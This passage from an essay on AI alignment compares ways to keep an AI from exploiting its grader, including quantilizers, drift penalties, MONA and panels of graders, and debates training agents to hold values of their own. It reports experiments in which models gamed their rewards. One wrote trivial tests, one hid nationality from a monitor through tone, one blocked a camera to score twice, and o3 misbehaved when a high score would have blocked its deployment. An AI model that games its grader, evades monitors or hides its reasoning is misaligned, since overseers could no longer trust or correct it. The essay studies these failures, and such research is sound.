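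| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee here is near q = 0.03, but designers can find that point only if they know the average hidden harm, which is hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened.

*When to use quantilization* points out another limit. The guarantee assumes that the grader misses only harms. If the grader can also miss unlimited benefits, discarding low-graded plans may discard those benefits, and only copying people has a guarantee. The post considers this second assumption more fitting for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have complicated effects far into the future. For narrower tasks, a quantilizer is useful if doing somewhat better than people is enough, and if the grader and the human plans together reflect everything that matters. The author thought experiments were still needed to show whether any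 important task meets these conditions.

The cap also applies to excellent plans. If people would propose an excellent plan once in ten million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in 100,000 attempts. It would never propose a plan that people would never propose.

### Penalizing drift from a reference policy

In training, developers often use a softer limit. They start from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty as the trained policy moves away from it. If S is the trained policy and D the reference, training tries to maximize

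average grade − β · KL(S ‖ D),

where KL is the measure of distance from the over-optimization experiments and β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that reward models give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers keep retraining them, as *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes. A model that stays close to ordinary text will rarely produce gibberish.

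The policy with the best total makes each plan's probability proportional to

D(p) · e^(G(p)/β).

This formula doesn't limit how much more likely a single plan can become. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times. If the grader scores that plan 20 points above all the others, its probability relative to theirs rises by a factor of e^20, about 485 million. The trained policy then chooses the disastrous plan 99.8% of the time.

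A small KL divergence is a much weaker assurance than a quantilizer's cap. The divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so it can stay small even if the policy makes one rare plan far more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, and chooses the one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could choose it about 38% of the time.

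How well the penalty works depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. If value and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, a penalty with β = 0.5 yields plans with an average true value of 2. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the exponential in the formula grows faster than large errors become rare, so the policy can keep raising its total by favouring plans with ever rarer errors. Kwa and colleagues likewise concluded that a KL penalty doesn't fix heavy-tailed errors.

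Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add in *MONA* that the distance a drift penalty measures isn't directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. Developers also struggle to choose the penalty's weight, β, when they can't detect the failures they want to prevent. Turner and Baker's appendix doesn't discuss drift penalties, but their question about which distribution to trust applies here too. The best practical argument for the penalty is that it keeps a model to the kinds of answers its grader has learned to judge.

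### Grading one action at a time

Designers can also give the grader less to judge. For example, the overseer of an approval-directed agent rates single actions. With ten possible actions at each of fifty steps, the overseer scores 500 actions in an episode, while a grader of whole plans would have to be robust to 10^50 possible plans. The advantage shrinks if an action can be a long text, as Turner objected.

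Simple actions that each look harmless can add up to a bad plan. Buying zirconium oxide, renting a workshop and hiring a stone cutter could each look like reasonable steps toward making diamonds, but together they could produce imitation ones. An agent trained on the total of its ratings may also learn to take actions now that make the overseer easier to fool later. Rating each action separately doesn't remove this incentive if later ratings still affect how the agent learns to choose earlier actions.

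### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), to remove that incentive. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had debated grader-optimization with Turner.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i on the sum of the current and all later rewards,

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T.

MONA trains it only on

r_i + A_i,

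where A_i is the overseer's judgment, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful. What actually happens later doesn't change the reward for the earlier action.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge gives any correct set of tests 0.1, whether it is thorough or trivial. The program then scores 0.6 with the thorough tests or 1.0 with the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the totals, 0.7 and 1.1, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the judge's 0.1, which is the same for both sets of tests, so the agent gains nothing by writing tests that make its later job easy.

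Farquhar and colleagues prove this in terms of influence. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action affects and that in turn affects what the agent is optimizing. In ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects later rewards that also count. Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for instance by making a bad action sound useful.

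#### Three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps influenced the training of earlier ones.

One environment was a version of the programming example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. The first model then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. Each method ran ten times with different random seeds.

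In another environment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income.

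Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score, which shows that the model's decisions depended on nationality. The change did not affect the MONA model, whose score was about the highest possible without the hidden information.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. Even when the researchers started with an agent that already blocked the camera, it stopped doing so after MONA training.

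Another experiment used an auction game in which two bidders could collude over several rounds, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

#### Where the approval comes from

The results depended on not basing approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the resulting decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this now raised the summary's own reward.

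An overseer could instead ask a prediction market how useful an action will be, but traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary, predict a good score and raise the approval without telling the overseer why. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should usually predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next. This is less restrictive than approving only steps in a plan that the overseer could carry out alone.

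*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data released with the grid experiment, then replaced the experiment's exact approval with approval learned from examples.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

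The agents with learned approval mostly failed at the task, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and usually ran each setting only once. With more training, they might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. The exact approval in the original experiment came from an agent already known to behave well, and developers won't have such an agent for a new kind of task.

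#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can still surpass people. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, then in theory the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick a better action at every step. But it can't learn that a move is good if only later events would show it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would have trained the agent not to play it.

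The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Overseers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, which may severely restrict a very capable AI. Turner's objection to long written actions applies to long steps too.

MONA removes only an incentive to plan ahead that comes from training, so an agent that already had a long-term goal could still cheat over several steps. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought that better monitoring was enough for those systems and that MONA might make them less useful.

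### Using several graders

A panel of graders, often called an ensemble, can reduce errors that its members don't share. In the earlier model, where the grader's error had a standard deviation of 3, the best-graded of 1,000 plans had a true value of about 1.0. Averaging nine graders with independent errors reduces that standard deviation to 1 and raises the chosen plan's true value to 2.3.

Graders that learn from the same data are likely to share mistakes. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of 0.5, nine graders raise the value only to 1.3, and an unlimited number would raise it only to about 1.4.

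Designers can be more cautious and score each plan by its lowest grade. If two graders rate the zirconia factory at 900,000 and a third gives it zero, the plan scores zero. This also penalizes good plans that are unfamiliar. An excellent new press that two graders rate at 60,000 would score 3,000 if the third rated it that low because its design was unfamiliar.

Turner and Baker discuss a similar rule, which gives the lowest possible grade to any plan that seems suspicious. They argue that this is equivalent to specifying a grader that is good enough across all possible plans. A cautious panel also acts as a single grader, so a grader-optimizer will look for plans that every member overrates. The best answer to this objection is that such plans may be much rarer than plans that one member overrates.

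The Go experiments suggest how much rarer it is for one exploit to fool several graders. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the adversary that almost always beat KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. But a human player on the research team adapted the strategy after a few games and then often beat Leela Zero. Separately trained systems can share a weakness even when one attack rarely works on both, and an actor that trains against the whole panel of graders would have time to adapt.

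### Raising the actor and grader together

Developers could also improve the grader whenever they improve the actor. Turner and Baker describe the aim as ensuring that, at every stage t, the actor A_t cannot exploit its grader G_t. But if each stage has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in fifty stages is about 40%.

Turner and Baker doubt that the method would work even at the start. They suspect that a human-level grader can't withstand a human-level actor that knows how the grader scores plans, and they see no reason this would change as both become more intelligent.

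Developers can give the grader more computing power or time than the actor, and they can correct the grader when they catch the actor exploiting an error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes such correction as an advantage but warns that the actor may find errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

Its figures from Go suggest that a grader would need much more training than its actor. An adversary could beat the original KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and a hardened version after 6%. Hardening meant the attack needed about twenty times as much training, but a grader that resembled the hardened KataGo might still lose with sixteen times its actor's training.

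The essay also describes a case where defenders eventually won. Attackers repeatedly broke early ciphers, and in 1999 they broke the encryption standard that the United States had introduced in 1975. Its 2001 replacement had withstood two decades of serious attempts when the essay appeared in 2023. Even so, the essay estimated only a 20% chance that machine-learning systems would become robust before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

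### Showing the grader the actor's reasoning

Shah's proposal to show the grader the reasoning behind a plan addresses the problem of informed oversight, which is how to give a grader what the actor knows. For example, if the reasoning included the fact that the grader counts zirconia as diamond, the grader could reject the zirconia factory without knowing anything about gemstones.

Turner and Baker consider penalizing an actor for thinking about its grader's weaknesses. They object that designers would need a way to read the actor's thoughts, although grader-optimization was supposed to let people judge only the results. The part that checks the thoughts could also have weaknesses. Shah thinks developers need informed oversight even if they want an AI that cares about diamonds rather than a grader's score. If the AI puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and they reward it because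 they didn't notice the picture, they may train it to want pictures.

A language model writes out much of its reasoning as a chain of thought, which developers could easily let the grader read. But a model penalized for bad reasoning may just stop writing it down, and if omitting the reasoning gets the same grade as abandoning it, training reinforces both equally. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

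In their loan experiment, the monitor read everything the model wrote, and the model still passed on the nationality. This seems to confirm the danger, but penalties on reasoning can't be the only cause of disguise. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality openly, and it still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. Developers who stop grading the reasoning may therefore still not be able to trust it.

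As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from its automated graders during reinforcement learning. This withholds information that Shah wants the grader to have, in the hope that the reasoning will remain honest enough for people and other monitors to use. Those monitors can also create some pressure for models to disguise their reasoning, even if they supply no reward. If developers keep changing the training until a model passes the monitor, they are selecting for models that pass.

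MONA partly avoids the conflict. When the reasoning and the final answer are separate steps, the answer's success doesn't add to the reward for the reasoning, so the model has less reason to hide messages there. A grader could then score the reasoning separately, although the model could still learn to write reasoning that merely sounds good to the grader.

### Assumptions and costs

| Repair | What it assumes | What capability it gives up |
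|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Honest plans are common among the plans that pass, or the actor considers them first | Any improvement beyond the threshold |
| Quantilizing | Designers have a distribution whose hidden harm is very low, and the grader misses harms but no large benefits | Plans that people would almost never propose |
| Drift penalty | The reference policy is safe, and very large grading errors are extremely rare | Useful behaviour far from the reference policy |
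| Approval of single actions | There are few actions, and the overseer can foresee where each one leads | Complex actions and plans that the overseer can't follow |
| MONA | The overseer can judge each step, and the approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes | Strategies whose value only later results reveal |
| Several graders with cautious scoring | The graders rarely make the same mistake | Good plans that any one grader underrates |
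| Raising actor and grader together | The grader stays far enough ahead at every stage | Any increase in the actor's ability that the grader can't yet match |
| Informed oversight | The reasoning is honest and the grader understands it | Plans whose reasoning the grader can't follow |

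## Agents that hold the goal themselves

The repairs keep an actor that aims at high grades and try to make the grader's mistakes matter less. Turner would rather train a values-executor, an agent that itself wants diamonds, because it would have no reason to choose a plan that earns a high grade without producing any.

### What Turner means by a value

Turner defines a value, which he also calls a shard, as an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts. For example, a student values doing well at school if, in a range of situations, something in her thinking favours plans that lead to learning, good grades and her classmates' respect. She can hold this value without a complete theory of what a good education is.

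His main example is a person who values candy. The value consists of a few thousand small rules, such as these:

- If candy comes into the centre of view, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, start planning how to get some.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

Tens of thousands of rewarding experiences have shaped these rules over the person's life. The planning rule activates the person's general ability to plan, so the person can be clever and persistent about getting candy even though each rule is crude.

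The person's policy π: C → A maps a mental context in C to an action in A, which can be a decision about what to think about next. The candy value is part of the circuitry that computes π. It doesn't take a plan and return a number, as a grader G does. Turner therefore calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, because it applies an operation to the wrong kind of object. Argmax needs a score for every plan, and the candy value doesn't supply one.

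### A planner that takes small steps

Turner's program for a diamond-making agent, which Shah took for a grader-optimizer, considers five changes at a time and adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. Here is how a run might go, using made-up changes and the earlier figures for diamond presses.

| Round | Proposed change | Predicted diamonds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paint the workshop | 0 | Reject |
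| 1 | Buy a diamond press | 200 | Adopt |
| 2 | Replace the press with a zirconia furnace | 0 | Reject |
| 2 | Buy 199 more presses | 40,000 | Adopt |
| 3 | Five further changes | 40,000 or fewer | Reject all five and act |

The agent looked at only nine changes. It adopted the first press without checking the other three proposals in that round, one of which might have been a mine that would yield 5,000 diamonds. It may also have missed a plan far better than the factory. But carrying out a plan can involve more searching, such as a research project on better ways to make diamonds.

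Turner calls the program preliminary, and the published version mistakenly creates each changed plan but then predicts the consequences of the unchanged one. Run literally, it would never let the agent adopt anything. The program also fits poorly with the claim about type errors, because its diamond component returns a number for every plan, so an argmax over that number is possible even though the agent doesn't run one.

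### Imperfect rules can still add up to a value

Turner claims that values needn't be robust. If the person in his example lost the rule about salivating, or if the rule applied at a hunger level of 14 instead of 20, they would still value candy. But other changes matter a great deal. If flowers replaced candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

Even a harmful influence may do little damage if it is seldom active. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, his kindness will lead him to stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. Foster pointed out that dependence on context also has a drawback, since a value an AI shows in one situation may be inactive in another where its designers want it.

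Byrnes objected that a grader can tolerate small defects too. Suppose a grader scores each plan by comparing it with a billion graded patterns and taking a weighted average. Designers could probably delete a few patterns without affecting how well it grades ordinary plans. But a grader-optimizer would search for the unusual plans to which the remaining patterns give the most inaccurate scores, so tolerating a few deletions doesn't show that the grader can withstand that search.

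Another commenter doubted that small changes to a value always have small effects. Slightly strengthening the interest in candy, for example, might suddenly make it seem worthwhile to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt shifts will occur. He considers them a key source of danger and wants researchers to find out which changes cause them. He claims that many defects in a value are harmless, but that nobody can yet predict which ones.

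### Whether the search serves the value or targets it

Turner also claims that values steer an agent's search and are not what the search maximizes. One defender of this view offered an analogy in which a network that produces realistic faces makes 10,000 images, and an unreliable face detector picks the five it scores highest. The defender bet that all five would still be faces. Searching all possible images for the highest scores would instead turn up strange images that fool the detector.

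The defender's opponent agreed with the prediction, but only up to a limit. Picking the best of 10,000 images provides about 13 bits of selection, because 2^13 is roughly 8,000. The method is safe if fooling the detector takes more selection than that, and the opponent didn't know how much it takes. Repeating the process would also add more selection. On this account, a values-executor is safe for much the same reason as a quantilizer. Its plans come from a source that seldom produces plans that would fool it.

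The two also argued about an AI that earns rewards for getting paid. During training, it develops a component that estimates how good each situation is, and this component would rate a pile of counterfeit money very highly. The defender thought the AI still wouldn't become a counterfeiter, because it never had counterfeit money during training and so no reward ever strengthened an interest in making some. The opponent answered that a smart agent compares many plans, and that one able to think of opening a printing shop can also think of printing money. The opponent expected training to produce a general planner that targets the estimate itself and looks for any way to raise it.

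Another commenter accepted Turner's account of how people usually behave but thought it described immature agents. In the commenter's example, a pandemic closes value-child's school and he goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island. She bakes cakes and never disciplines him, and he can put off his recorded lessons forever. The habits that kept him working at school no longer apply. The commenter thought a capable child would examine those habits, conclude that he values hard work, and make it an explicit goal that he can plan for anywhere.

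But an explicit goal can be maximized, and the child might define it badly. The commenter gave the example of a kind person who turns many kind habits into a single moral theory and follows it to extremes. This is a serious problem for Turner because he wants an AI that can make diamonds in unfamiliar situations, where fixed habits fail and explicit goals are useful.

### Avoiding thoughts that would mislead it

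The remaining claim is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will avoid tricking itself into acting against its values. In Turner's example, a diamond-making AI could spend the next hour imagining, in detail, a superintelligence that argues for its own construction. The argument might persuade the AI to give the plan to build the superintelligence the highest score a computer can hold. But the AI first has to decide whether to spend the hour that way. It predicts that it would fall for a trick and make few diamonds, so it scores the idea −1 and works on its presses instead.

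Turner illustrates this with a story about value-child's first day at school. The boy's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class and learn less. He wants to work hard and sees that the conversation will stop him, so he gets away from it by asking a classmate about problem 3. He never considers how anyone, himself included, would rate his plan.

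Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, described similar reasoning in terms of two functions. U is the ideal standard that an agent wants to meet, and E is its imperfect way of judging plans. When the agent uses E to judge the plan "search widely and do whatever E scores highest", it predicts that the search would turn up something with a high E and a low U, so it gives the plan a low score. Wei Dai objected that he doesn't know his own ideal standard, so it is unclear what E is supposed to approximate. Turner thinks people don't need a hidden U, and that they use their ordinary values to judge plans about thinking in the same way as they judge other plans.

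An agent can avoid a misleading thought only if it predicts that the thought will mislead it. Turner also accepts that one value can fool another. In his example, a desire for luxury proposes buying a golden laptop and emphasizes that this would help the economy, to win the support of the person's altruism. He compares this to motivated reasoning and guesses that it would disappear once an agent was smart enough to settle conflicts among its values. Until then, part of the agent is looking for arguments that will fool another part.

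Turner addresses the objection that a smarter agent will consider more options and so run into more of its own errors. He replies that an agent that wants diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that leads it to deceive itself. Shah is less confident. An agent can want to keep its values without knowing how, and he points out that if people could edit their own brains, several of them probably wouldn't be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

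### Training an AI to want diamonds

Wei Dai asked how the mother in the parable was supposed to produce value-child. Turner answered that he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that some people do care about working hard, so such a mind is possible. He suggested giving the boy M&Ms and praise when he works, explaining what the reward is for, and showing him films whose heroes work hard and behave well.

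In outline, his plan for diamonds is to take a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and reward it when it collects diamonds. Developers hope that the model's concept of a diamond contributes to the actions that earn rewards, so that training strengthens that concept's influence on later decisions. Once the agent wants diamonds and can reflect on itself, it should try to keep wanting them, because a future self with other interests would make fewer.

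Designers would then have to judge what the AI does in training, but not every plan it might think of afterwards. Turner says the story leaves open questions, including whether the model would learn to want diamonds. Wanting bright stones or high grades might fit the same rewards. Shah raised the problem with the example of a boy he called "almost-value-child", who learns to value difficult challenges instead of good schoolwork. He therefore enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

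### How the old problem can return

Shah's main objection is that designers who misjudge an AI's behaviour will instil the wrong value. For example, they may unknowingly reward it for a picture of diamonds. They may also reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks. Those thoughts lead to diamonds in training, but the AI may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had argued that values are what optimize hard, and Shah replied that this is why a wrong value is dangerous.

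Shah therefore thinks that missing a rule about salivating is a poor comparison. He worries that designers will end up with a thousand rules about something other than diamonds, not that they will leave out one of a thousand rules for wanting diamonds.

Byrnes made the same point about words. An AI that wants diamonds wants diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding can differ from ours just as a grader's can. When it finds an object that fits its concept but not ours, it will think it has discovered an excellent way to make diamonds. The conflict seems to disappear only if we ignore the people who wanted the diamonds, who will think the AI has exploited a loophole.

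Some concepts are also vague even when nobody is searching for loopholes. One commenter asked what an AI that valued humans would do. It might keep them alive in comas, or kill them and preserve their history. It would also have to decide whether copying a mind into a computer counts as death. A concept that works for everyday decisions may not clearly settle such questions, but a powerful AI would have to act on some answer.

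Turner denies that a difference in values is an instance of the optimizer's curse. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner would dislike. Turner accepts that an AI that wants paperclips would be deadly, but he says this is because it would take resources that people need. He is right that the mechanism differs, and the difference matters when designers look for a remedy, but a universe of quartz would still be a bad outcome for them whatever the mechanism.

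Wei Dai added that people hold their own values and still join cults and adopt crazy ideologies, even though they consider few plans and aren't trying to score well with a grader. Turner answered that in most of these cases, someone else had shaped the ideas to win converts. Wei Dai thought that many destructive ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

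This is a larger problem for an AI than for a person because an AI may think much more. Suppose one line of thought in ten million seriously misleads the thinker. A person who follows a thousand a day will meet one about every 27 years. An AI that follows a billion a day will meet a hundred daily. If it recognizes and avoids 99% of them, it will still be misled by one a day. Wei Dai would therefore like researchers to work out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AIs can think any thought safely or at least know which ones are dangerous.

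### A factory that weighs impurities

Shah tested Turner's distinction on a hypothetical AI that wants diamonds and runs many factories. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves more impurities in the stones, and it isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It has reason to think hard about this question, because with so many factories even a saving of 0.001% is large.

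Suppose the process would let one factory make 48,000 stones instead of 40,000. If the AI assigns probability q to the impure stones counting as diamonds, it expects 48,000q diamonds from the new process. This is more than 40,000 only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. The AI also has a reason to investigate before it decides, because if it switches and the stones don't count, it loses all 40,000 diamonds.

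A grader-optimizer, by contrast, adopts the process if it knows the grader will count all 48,000 stones as diamonds, even if it doubts that they are. It may still investigate, but it will investigate the grader rather than the stones, to find out how much impurity the grader overlooks.

The comparison is less one-sided when either standard could be wrong. The table assumes that the designers would reject the impure stones and that the grader-optimizer predicts its grader correctly.

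| Whose standard is mistaken | Values-executor | Grader-optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Keeps the old process | Keeps the old process |
| The grader counts impure stones | Keeps the old process | Switches |
| The AI's own concept of a diamond includes impure stones | Switches | Keeps the old process |

If the designers used the same lenient grader in training, they may have rewarded impure stones, and the AI may have learned a lenient concept from those stones. The values-executor would then switch too, because of the same error.

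Shah asked how the factory AI's work on its concept of a diamond differs from hardening a grader against attack. The AI's plans for saving energy could distort that concept, so it has to work to protect the concept from them. Turner replied that a values-executor may run into errors by accident but tries to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for them because they raise its grade.

Turner's reply works for an AI that treats a borderline stone as a reason for doubt. An AI that never questions its concept of a diamond will make whichever of the things it calls diamonds is easiest to make. Shah argued that an agent that can't question its standard has no errors in that standard to avoid, and that one that can might be careful whichever design it has. Even the Bill who only wants to believe he has diamonds might study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure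 he would still be the one who felt the accomplishment. He wouldn't produce diamonds, but he would be protecting his own standard from mistakes.

### One thing to get right or two

Foster argued that fewer things have to go right with a values-executor than with a grader-optimizer. Designers of a grader-optimizer need both an actor that aims at grades and a grader that this actor can't exploit, while designers of a values-executor need only an actor that aims at diamonds. The actor must have the right concept in either case, and Foster saw no reason why "diamond" should be harder to learn than "the grader". Even if it is somewhat harder, he thought the added difficulty was far smaller than that of building an unexploitable grader.

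As a hypothetical example, if designers have a 70% chance of instilling either goal and an independent 50% chance of building a good enough grader, a values-executor succeeds 70% of the time. A grader-optimizer succeeds only 35% of the time, because it needs both the intended goal and a good enough grader.

Shah doesn't think these chances are independent. To instil the right value, designers have to judge the AI's plans accurately during training, or they will reward the wrong thoughts. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a robust grader. Suppose they have a 50% chance of learning to judge plans well enough, a 70% chance of instilling a goal if they do, and no chance if they don't. Both designs then have a 35% chance of success, so the design with only one task loses its advantage.

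Shah called his argument very loose and said it could fail because instilling a value might only require judging plans 80% as well as possible, while a grader-optimizer might need a grader that is better than 99%. This gap is plausible, because training can recover from some mistaken rewards. But some mistakes do more harm than their frequency suggests. Real diamonds and pictures of diamonds look alike, so every reward for a real diamond may also strengthen the agent's interest in how diamonds look. Designers can weaken that interest by penalizing the pictures, but rewarding even a few by mistake strengthens it further.

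Turner tried to summarize how hard he and Shah considered each task. The ratings for Shah are Turner's guesses.

| Task | Turner's rating | Turner's guess at Shah's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Make an actor aim at grades | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make those grades lead to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent hold values of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Make those values lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

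Judging by these ratings, the disagreement is about degree. Shah wrote elsewhere that he is uncertain whether a somewhat wrong grader does less harm than somewhat wrong values. He also rejected the idea that two sources of error must be worse than one, because that depends on how large the errors are. For example, he would happily accept an AI that pursued his present goals, even though they differ a little from what he would want after ideal reflection.

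Shah said Foster could settle the matter by describing either a failure that affects grader-optimizers and has no equally likely counterpart among values-executors, or a method that instils values without also producing a robust grader. Foster proposed reading the AI's thoughts. If developers understood why a model makes each decision, they could reward only decisions made for the right reasons, even when the plans were too complicated to judge. Shah said he would count this as judging the plans accurately. The same ability would let developers catch a grader-optimizer that had chosen a plan because the plan fools the grader.

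Foster thought an important difference between the two uses was that a grader-optimizer would be safe only while people kept reading its thoughts, and it would have no wish for them to continue. An AI that wanted diamonds would itself try to stay on course. He asked why anyone with such good tools would use them to restrain an AI instead of giving it the right goal.

Shah answered that we often don't know what goal to give an AI. People may want one that does some scientific research and nothing more, or one that helps them work out what they value. He thought values-executors suited such tasks poorly. He expected some third design to work best, but would choose a grader-optimizer over a values-executor. The diamond example avoids this difficulty because the designers already know what they want. By the end, Shah felt that he and Foster had basically converged, although Foster still found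 values-executors more promising.

### Using a grader as a teacher

Both sides accept using graders during training. Turner said "Sure" to the idea of using a grader to make an actor care about diamonds. Shah would use methods such as debate and iterated amplification to detect when an agent has learned to want something subtly different from what its designers intended.

The grader still has to be good enough for this job. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal. If the AI learns to fool the grader, it will learn the wrong things and retain them after the grader is gone.

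Turner fears that people will waste years trying to build graders that nobody can exploit. He would spend more of that time studying how rewards change a network's internal computations and learning to interpret them. Shah would study this too, but would keep working on better oversight because he thinks developers need it to instil any goal.

### Preferences that carry over unevenly

Turner's story requires that a value learned in training keep guiding the AI in new situations. The tests of o3 and gpt-oss-120b suggest that it does so only sometimes. After alignment training, o3 almost never falsified the log, but it still sometimes misbehaved when a high score would have prevented its deployment.

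Foster's warning about context would lead us to expect roughly this. The training may have given o3 a preference for honesty that is stronger when someone asks it to keep records than when its own deployment is at stake. But the model may instead have learned what developers look for in some kinds of test, in which case it behaved well in the log test without caring about honest records.

Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users. It did so on short programming tasks but slightly favoured the grader on others. Stronger training might have made the new preference active on more tasks. Where that preference was weak, the model's original leaning toward the grader may have determined its behaviour. Designers who want an AI to make diamonds therefore have to consider how widely the value they train into it applies, and what the AI will pursue where that value doesn't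 apply.

The promise-keeping test is weaker evidence here because the late version of o3 was trained for ability. Its results show how honesty can come to depend on a grader, but they don't show how well deliberate honesty training works.

Results from inoculation prompting are more encouraging for Turner's approach. Telling models during training that they may cheat leaves the rewarded actions much the same, but the models seem to generalize differently from them. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on the thoughts it strengthens, and his advice that the mother should tell her son what the M&Ms are for.
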